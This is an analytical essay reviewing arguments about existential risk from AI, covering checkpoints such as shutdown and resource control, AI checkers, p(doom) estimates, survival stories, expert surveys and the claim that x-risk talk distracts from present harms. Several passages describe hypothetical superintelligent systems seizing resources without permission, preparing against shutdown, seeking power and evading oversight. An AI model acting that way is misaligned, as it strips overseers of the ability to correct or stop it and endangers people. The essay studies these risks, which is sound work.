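Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct and assess three popular arguments against focusing on existential risk from AI: the claim that this focus distracts from present harms, an argument from human frailty, and an argument from checkpoints for intervention.

According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human failings. Designers overlook what a system might do, users trust it too much or misuse it, and regulators put their own interests first. If every route to disaster involves failings like these, people can reduce the danger by reducing the failings, which they have good reasons to do anyway. There would then be little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeover.

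Swoboda and colleagues agree that this approach would reduce many serious risks, but they find the conclusion unconvincing. Knowing which failings matter most requires studying the disasters they could cause. Research groups might also each act sensibly but produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender could call their lack of coordination another human failing. But if every technological disaster counts as human failure, the argument becomes trivial and gives no guidance on what to fix.

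People may also be unable to overcome their failings well enough to identify and manage the risk reliably. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they can, because leading experts such as Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one side must be badly wrong.

### Checkpoints for intervention

The checkpoints argument grants that a superintelligence might one day exist and have goals that conflict with ours. It holds that people would still have several opportunities to prevent a disaster:

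- They can decide not to build it.
- They can keep control of the energy, chips and other resources it needs.
- They can decide not to create a fully automated economy, without which it would depend on human workers.
- They can refuse it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- They can shut it down if it becomes a threat.

Pinker imagines a malevolent, tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer" and advises, "Don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues also cite Blake Richards and others, who argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would try to preserve people because it would need them, as people need oxygen-producing plants. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off.

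Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists, because they expect it to obtain resources and access without permission and to prepare for attempts to shut it down. They see more promise in the decision whether to build it, but stopping it at that point requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and cooperate to prevent anyone from building it. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risks. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

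They dismiss the later checkpoints too quickly. They rely mostly on the definition of superintelligence, which does not guarantee that every plan would work or go unnoticed. A system that still needed human helpers or new factories would give people time to react. Shutdown and limits on access are also useful against dangerous systems that are not yet superintelligent, which will probably come first.

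Having many checkpoints is less reassuring if the same pressure could defeat them all. Suppose each of five checkpoints has an even chance of stopping a dangerous system. If they work independently, only about 3 percent of dangerous systems get past all five. But if fear of falling behind a rival leads people to ignore every checkpoint half the time, and the checkpoints work as before the other half, about 52 percent get through.

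That fear is still strong, but some company leaders now say they want to slow down. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, reports that Dario Amodei called in September for the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly signed, Demis Hassabis supported the call more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Goertzel, who has long worked on general AI, calls the proposal "dubious". Signing also commits a company to much less than an agreement with inspections and penalties would.

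### Tests and AI checkers

Pinker expects ordinary correction to keep working. He argues in Popular Science that, the more fantastic stories aside, engineers develop AI in small steps, test it before use and keep adjusting it for safety, as they do with any other technology.

This was ordinary correction, in which people noticed a failure, stopped and changed the system. Together with the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, it shows that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay for safety. But the pause lasted only eleven days, and OpenAI itself decided when to end it. Stopping for a year while competitors continued would be much harder.

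People can also use other capable AI systems to help them oversee a more capable one. Carlsmith hopes that developers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. An AI checker can read far more than any person, and finding a flaw is often easier than producing the work.

Using models to check other models works only if the checkers are reliable. Models trained in similar ways may overlook the same faults. Developers can plant faults in a system and count how many the checker reports, but this tests only for the kinds of fault they already know about.

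## How likely a catastrophe is

The last step of the argument is that the chance of an existential catastrophe is high enough to matter now. Researchers often call this chance "p(doom)". According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating it, and "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. Researchers' estimates in 2026 range from below 1 percent to 70 percent, partly because they describe different events over different periods.

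### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes four ways this could happen. It considers a period of a few thousand years. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI systems govern but leave people free in their private lives.

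In the first story, a technical plateau, the science is too hard and nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to be a threat. Cappelen and colleagues object that AI systems could help improve AI, and that AI may not need to be superintelligent to be a threat, since millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy might be enough. Larger language models may never learn to plan well, or developers may run out of human text to train them on, but such obstacles seem more likely to delay powerful AI by decades than by thousands of years.

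In the second, a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. The ban would have to last even though people disagree about the danger and companies and governments want the benefits. A developer that succeeds keeps much of the reward while everyone shares the risk, so some developers may carry on even if they all agree that the risk is too high.

Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could lead to a ban. Small accidents are likely but would convince few people that a ban is needed, while one large enough to convince everyone is much less likely. The accident would also have to be clearly caused by AI and hard to blame on a flaw that engineers could fix. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars have not been banned even though they kill more than a million people a year. Safety work that prevents a medium-sized accident may also prevent the ban that would have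 followed. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 fit the description of small accidents, since they led to warnings but not to a ban.

In the third story, alignment, AI becomes extremely powerful but has no reason to destroy people. It could simply be indifferent to them, for example because it cares only about abstract mathematics or leaves for outer space. But companies want AI workers that advance their interests against those of other firms, and almost any goal requires resources that people also use. Developers would also replace an AI that left for space with one they could put to work, so indifferent AI would not end the danger.

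In the fourth, oversight, dangerous systems exist but people reliably detect them and switch them off. This depends on supervisors, off switches and monitoring programs that can all fail, and small risks add up over time. If the risk of destruction were 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 3,000 years would be about 5 percent. AI could help to make AI safer, but Cappelen and colleagues expect new abilities to sometimes advance faster than the safeguards, and developers who have a safe system to keep making it more powerful.

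The objection to oversight is much weaker over a shorter period. At the same yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the chance of surviving until 2100 is about 93 percent. If better safeguards halved the yearly risk every decade, the total risk would never exceed about 2 percent.

### Multiplying the failures

Destruction requires all four stories to fail, so its probability is a product:

P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(ban fails) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

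If each has a 50 percent chance of failing, the result is about 6 percent. It rises to 41 percent if each has an 80 percent chance of failing, and to 66 percent if each has a 90 percent chance.

Each figure after the first has to assume that the earlier stories have failed. Cappelen and colleagues compare this with a castaway whom either of two companies might rescue. The relevant figure for the second company is the chance that it sends a boat when the first has not. Suppose each company sends a boat half the time. If they act independently, the castaway stays stranded 25 percent of the time. But if bad weather often stops both, so that 80 percent of the time when the first company sends no boat the second doesn't either, the castaway stays stranded 40 percent of the time. Competition between AI developers could similarly make several stories fail together, just as it could defeat several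 checkpoints at once.

Cappelen and colleagues work through several imaginary people's views. The middle columns give the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail:

| View | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
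| Hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of 9 on each of the four stories, which multiplies to a factor of 6,561 (9^4) on the chance of destruction. Moderate disagreements about each story can therefore produce a much larger disagreement about the overall risk.

Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's view because each story faces serious difficulties. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus together a 50 percent chance must be at least 90 percent confident in alignment or oversight to keep the chance of destruction at 5 percent or below. This is a fair challenge to anyone who calls the risk negligible, but it does not show that the risk is high, because it does not determine whether a story with serious difficulties should get a 10 percent chance or a 60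 percent chance. There may also be other ways to survive. A fifth story with an even chance of success would halve every figure in the last column.

### Premises instead of survival stories

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith asked what would have to happen for AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

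1. Developers can affordably build AI systems that plan and understand their situation well enough to gain power: 65 percent.
2. They have strong incentives to do so: 80 percent.
3. It is much harder to build such systems without a tendency to seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that have it but still look attractive to use: 40 percent.
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65 percent.
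5. This grows until people have permanently lost power: 40 percent.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

Both methods multiply probabilities, and each survival story describes what happens if a premise is false. They differ in which claims the reader has to doubt. A cautious person might give any specific claim about the distant future only a 20 percent chance of being true. If the claims are four survival stories, each has an 80 percent chance of failing, and the chance of destruction is 41 percent. If they are four premises of an argument for disaster, the chance is 0.16 percent. The person was equally cautious both times, but the answers contradict each other, because the same safeguard cannot have both an 80 percent and a 20 percent chance of failing. Readers can catch this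 mistake by estimating the probability of each premise and of its matching survival story, then checking that the two add up to 100 percent.

The number of steps matters too. Someone who answers "50 percent" every time gets 6 percent from four steps, 1.6 percent from six and 0.1 percent from ten, even if the longer lists only divide the same events more finely. A list of premises can also leave out other routes to the same disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) allows for two:

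p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

p1 is the chance that AI becomes able to transform the economy, and p2 is the chance that it then takes over. The other two probabilities are for separate failures, one of alignment and one of willingness to accept correction. If AI takes over, either failure is enough for doom. If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the chance of doom is about 19 percent, three times the result of multiplying all four together.

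### Estimates by AI researchers

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Coxon warned that the people building AI sincerely think it may kill everyone before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but called the risk from current models "low".

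Others soon gave higher figures, which describe different things:

| Person | Estimate | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of AI smarter than humans | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
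| Paul Christiano | About 10% | AI takeover | One year | None stated |
| Paul Christiano | Near 50% | AI takeover | Three years | AI companies take no proactive steps |

Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, says in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that the 50 percent figure is not meant to be precise. It reflects several basic disagreements about AI that remain unresolved, and he expects the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. The figure for Williams, who works at OpenAI, is second-hand and comes from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

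Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and an individual would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people would probably die, but a takeover could happen without extinction. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports the one-year figure, and EconoTimes (2026), in *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, reports the conditional three-year figure. Hinton also spoke at the lectures, and Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that both men warned that the time to solve alignment is quickly running out.

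In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If a takeover requires such a system, the two one-year figures imply about a 30 percent chance that, if one existed, it would take over within that year. Breaking down an estimate this way lets critics say whether they disagree about how soon the system will exist or about what it will do.

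VandeHei and Allen mention critics who think AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. This explanation fits Coxon poorly, since he gave up his job. Selection is a more serious problem, because researchers who think the risk is 1 percent have little reason to say so publicly. The mathematician Timothy Gowers is an exception. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains that he joined an advisory panel on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be, and that he is too uncertain to argue for any position.

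### What the surveys found

Surveys reduce this kind of selection by asking people who did not volunteer an opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated how likely progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in October 2025.

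The Forecasting Research Institute has newer results from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The experts' median answers, in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depended on how quickly AI progresses up to 2030:

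| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Under slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The institute's summary omits the number of experts who answered and the superforecasters' median for this question. Killing a tenth of humanity is much less than extinction, so the experts' figures for extinction would presumably be lower, though humanity could be permanently disempowered without a tenth of people dying.

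Superforecasters have been much less worried than AI experts about AI causing extinction, but not about it causing smaller disasters. In the same survey, they gave a median 70 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts' median was 62 percent.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which experts concerned about AI and sceptical forecasters discussed the risk at length, without either group moving far towards the other. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. They were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The concerned group gave this a 40 percent chance and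 the sceptics 30 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would do serious harm, and how severe it would be.

### How much the numbers are worth

People can test a weather forecaster by checking whether it rains on about 10 percent of the days when the forecast gives a 10 percent chance of rain. Nobody can do this for human extinction, which has never happened and would leave no one to check the forecast. Survival is also weak evidence against a high estimate. If the chance of a takeover within three years is 50 percent, so is the chance of getting through those years without one, and three safe years would only halve the odds of that estimate against the view that a takeover is impossible. Three safe years would not test Christiano's three-year estimate at all if companies took the steps he wants, because he made it on the assumption that they would not.

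*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that research on misbehaving AI systems can show that a particular kind of failure happens, but not how likely that failure is to end in extinction.

The answer can vary tenfold depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 percent among the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk, who were asked nearly the same question as in the 2023 survey. The audience had chosen to attend, and their question also specified that AI development continued unimpeded.

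AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that selection had little effect on its survey. About 15 percent of the 20,000 researchers contacted took part, and the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, not extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that the result did not come from worried researchers being more likely to respond. But it means that many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the question, and 5 percent is a natural answer from someone who thinks an event is unlikely and has to give a number.

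The questions may also make disaster seem more likely. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the survey because so many questions took the viewpoint of people worried about extinction. Members of the public gave a median estimate of 5 percent under one wording of an extinction question and 1 in 15 million under another.

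Open-ended survey questions can instead understate concern about extinction. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that asked researchers what worried them. Many named misinformation, job loss or surveillance. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance could easily answer that way, since those harms are far more likely. The survey's response rate was only 4 percent, according to AI Impacts.

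Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 question. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models agreed much more closely than human experts do, but they learned from much the same writing, so their agreement adds little evidence.

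AI Impacts admits that there is little reason to think researchers' forecasts are very reliable, but defends them as evidence that some people who work on AI take the danger seriously, which people used to deny. The survey is good evidence of that, but it does not establish whether the true risk is 1 percent or 20 percent.

### Forecasts of progress and forecasts of catastrophe

People can check forecasts of AI progress, and some have greatly underestimated it. A week before Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters expected one around 2035. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey about that year were mostly close. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 superforecasters expected AI to succeed at 80 percent of eight-hour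 software tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. Superforecasters have nevertheless been less worried than experts about extinction.

Faster AI progress than forecast is a reason to think a technical plateau less likely, but it is not direct evidence about the other three survival stories. If a moderate optimist who gave each story an even chance now gives the technical plateau only 10 percent, their estimate of destruction rises from about 6 percent to 11 percent. It would rise further if faster progress also made alignment and oversight more likely to fail, which is plausible because there would be less time to work on them. But someone can predict test scores and revenue correctly and still be wrong about whether a capable machine would turn against people or whether people could stop it. Predicting progress better than anyone else would not make company leaders better judges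 of whether their own safeguards will work.

The adversarial collaboration looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the concerned experts and the sceptics closer together. Answering one of the best questions it found would be expected to narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 1.2 points.

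## Whether the long-run concern draws attention from present harms

Some critics object more to the effect of discussing a possible AI catastrophe than to the estimates of its risk. They say that attention to a future disaster reduces attention to the damage AI does now, such as discrimination, fraud, job loss and injury to vulnerable users. This claim about cause and effect could be true or false whether or not the future danger is real.

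### Who makes the claim

The claim became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the dangers of language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the paper, promptly rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, arguing that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from the acts of the people and companies that use it. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's proposals but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's four authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms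 "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

Others soon agreed that the long-run concern draws attention from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software among the harms that deserved attention instead.

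*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay by O'Sullivan, is the fullest recent statement of the argument that the long-run concern draws attention from present harms. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that talk of superintelligence turns practical questions about corporate accountability into abstract puzzles, so that people such as Amazon's warehouse workers, whose movements software already dictates, receive less attention.

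Branko Marcetic made a milder version of the argument in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), during the debate that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. He accepts that people should worry about a future superintelligence but thinks they are forgetting what flawed AI does now. In the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely reported that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes had already taken off to support a boarding when officials found the mistake.

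In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) also take long-term risks seriously. They think extreme positions on superintelligence weaken AI governance. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems.

These critics have several effects in mind, and each needs its own evidence:

- Talk of extinction crowds out public worry about present harms. Surveys and experiments can test this.
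- It diverts money and talented people, which should show up in grants and careers.
- It shapes the law, so that legislators write rules for future systems and neglect existing ones.
- It flatters AI companies by making their products seem immensely powerful. To test this, someone would have to show that the warnings bring the companies investment or lighter regulation.

### The argument in premises

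Swoboda and colleagues used newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts to reconstruct the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms of today. They give it two premises. The first is that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives who want to regulate themselves dominate policy debates, leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that, if it has these effects, it distracts from today's harms. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

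Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have attracted investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of risk.

Swoboda and colleagues attribute AI executives' prominence in policy debates to the executives' money and existing power. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence, though they usually played down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues accept that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but they say companies in many industries lobby this way.

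Some writers find little evidence that AI companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. For example, when Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company took the feature offline and its chief executive called the results unacceptable. Frightening the public would also be a risky way to avoid regulation, because it might lead to more.

Politicians were also still addressing present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

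The second premise assumes that attention is limited, so that one concern gains only at the expense of another. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards and his co-authors defend this assumption by arguing that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about what matters. But concern about extinction could take attention from subjects unrelated to AI, or lead people to look more closely at AI in general. Swoboda and colleagues think such concern can increase attention to other AI risks, though they concede some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent a takeover.

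They conclude that the claim that long-run concern draws attention from present harms is "largely unsupported". This is a fair verdict on the published arguments, which mostly include no measurement of the effect. But a lack of evidence for distraction does not prove that there is none, and much of their own evidence consists of single examples from 2024. One of the seven co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, whose campaigns are criticised by people who make the distraction claim.

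### Experiments on public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi, is the best direct test. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

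Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to human existence, another read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

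Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Across the studies, the main questions were whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. Reading about existential threats changed the ratings as follows:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
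| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
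| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of those tests would be expected to give a P-value below 0.05 by luck.

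The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. Six of the seven changes in the ratings of immediate risks were increases, though only one was statistically significant. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

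The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in the second study. The distraction claim predicts a drop, and this one only just misses statistical significance. The third study did not replicate it. Its published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which includes a small drop but not one of 0.42.

The experiments cannot show the effect of years of headlines. Participants read five short texts and answered questions, whereas the critics worry about which stories editors choose month after month. Participants could also rate every risk a 10, but a newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to leave something else off. The participants were members of the public, not the officials and donors whose attention may matter more. Gilardi himself concludes, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that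 public discussion should not be "either-or".

News coverage from September 2026 offers a rough check on the longer-term effect. News outlets were still covering present harms when the extinction debate was at its height. During the same two weeks, CNN, The New York Times and The Washington Post published the reports that Marcetic cites on the Chinese ship and on students' dependence on AI. Nobody knows how much more such coverage there would have been without the debate.

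### Which messages move people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that talk of extinction is not good at holding people's attention, which suggests that it does not crowd out other concerns. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as reasons to act, for example by signing a petition.

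Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues campaign for action on catastrophic risk, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

The method compares messages with each other, so it does not show whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about jobs. Three messages may also represent a theme badly. For example, one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

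Internet search data suggest the same thing. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement on extinction risk. They rose a little in August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more, and searches for "AI regulation" also rose, after years near zero. In this case, a present harm seems to have drawn some attention to extinction. Search data are volatile, as Trippenbach and colleagues admit, and one episode is weak evidence of a general pattern.

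Public interest in extinction has also fluctuated. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a subject that people had largely stopped discussing. Six months later, it was back on the front pages.

### Money and talent

O'Sullivan argues that donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation, have paid for research on superintelligence and helped its supporters into government posts. He says young researchers see where the money and prestige are and choose their subjects accordingly. This is plausible, because grants influence what people study. His argument shows that research on superintelligence grew, but showing that this reduced work on present harms would require evidence that donors or researchers would otherwise have worked on those harms.

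The available grant figures do not show a decline in funding for work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the statement on extinction risk, Ford gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, much of it on present harms.

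These figures cover only a few organisations and stop in 2023. Foundations also plan their grants months ahead, so a shift in priorities might appear later. The figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a gradual decline.

Both kinds of work are small compared with the AI industry. Even if the ten foundations spent $200 million in one year, that would be less than 1 percent of the $25.2 billion invested in generative AI in 2023. O'Sullivan notes that researchers who might have worked on socially useful AI instead join laboratories that build ever larger language models. High salaries and access to computing power could explain that choice even if no one talked about extinction.

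### What the laws address

Events in 2023 give some support to the claim about law. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international summits naturally discuss global dangers and leave local ones to national governments. O'Sullivan adds that President Biden's executive order of 2023 covered discrimination and labour but placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

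Since then, most of the new American rules have come from the states. The three states with laws on catastrophic risk from advanced AI have also legislated on present harms:

| State | Catastrophic risk | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 (2025): large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | SB 243 (2025): companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts |
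| New York | RAISE Act (2025): similar duties, from January 2027 | Companion chatbot law (2025): similar safeguards, with regular reminders that the user is not talking to a person |
| Illinois | SB 315 (2026): independent audits of large developers, from 2028 | HB 3773 (2024): employers may not use AI that discriminates; a 2025 law bars AI from providing therapy |

Newsom signed California's two laws within about two weeks of each other. The chatbot law is at least as strong as SB 53, since it lets people injured by a violation sue, while enforcement of SB 53 is mostly up to the state's attorney general. In Illinois, the law on discrimination came first. Congress also acted on a present harm in 2025, when the Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

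So there is no sign in the laws that the long-run concern has displaced concern about present harms. We cannot tell from them what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, and the number of laws is a poor guide to how well states enforce them. But the clearest threat to laws on present harms has been an executive order whose stated aim was American dominance in AI. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Trump used the order in December 2025 to try to stop states from regulating AI, after Congress had declined to stop them. The order criticised Colorado's law against discrimination by AI. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, likewise observes that the opportunities of AI, not its risks, were driving many political decisions by then. As the head of Anthropic he has an interest in the matter, but the order supports his claim.

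Narayanan once argued that concern about long-run risks distracts from present harms, but in 2025 he wrote that he had been wrong. He separately considered the effects on individual opinions and on the groups that lobby for new policies, and thought the feared distraction had occurred in neither case. He also thought that campaigners on safety and on present harms had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were unwilling to cooperate.

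### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone also looks worth an enormous investment. He calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) claims that the threat of apocalypse misdirects opposition and regulation.

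Seymour does not accuse Coxon or Hubinger of lying, and his argument doesn't require it, because a sincere warning can still help sell a product. But if the warnings mainly helped the companies, they should make people more willing to leave the companies alone, and several critics of the industry have drawn the opposite conclusion. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies have such power over the human future. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) treats both job losses and security dangers as reasons to curb the industry's power. The 2023 statement also came mainly from outside the industry. Its organisers wrote in TIME that most signatories were academics who did not work for AI companies.

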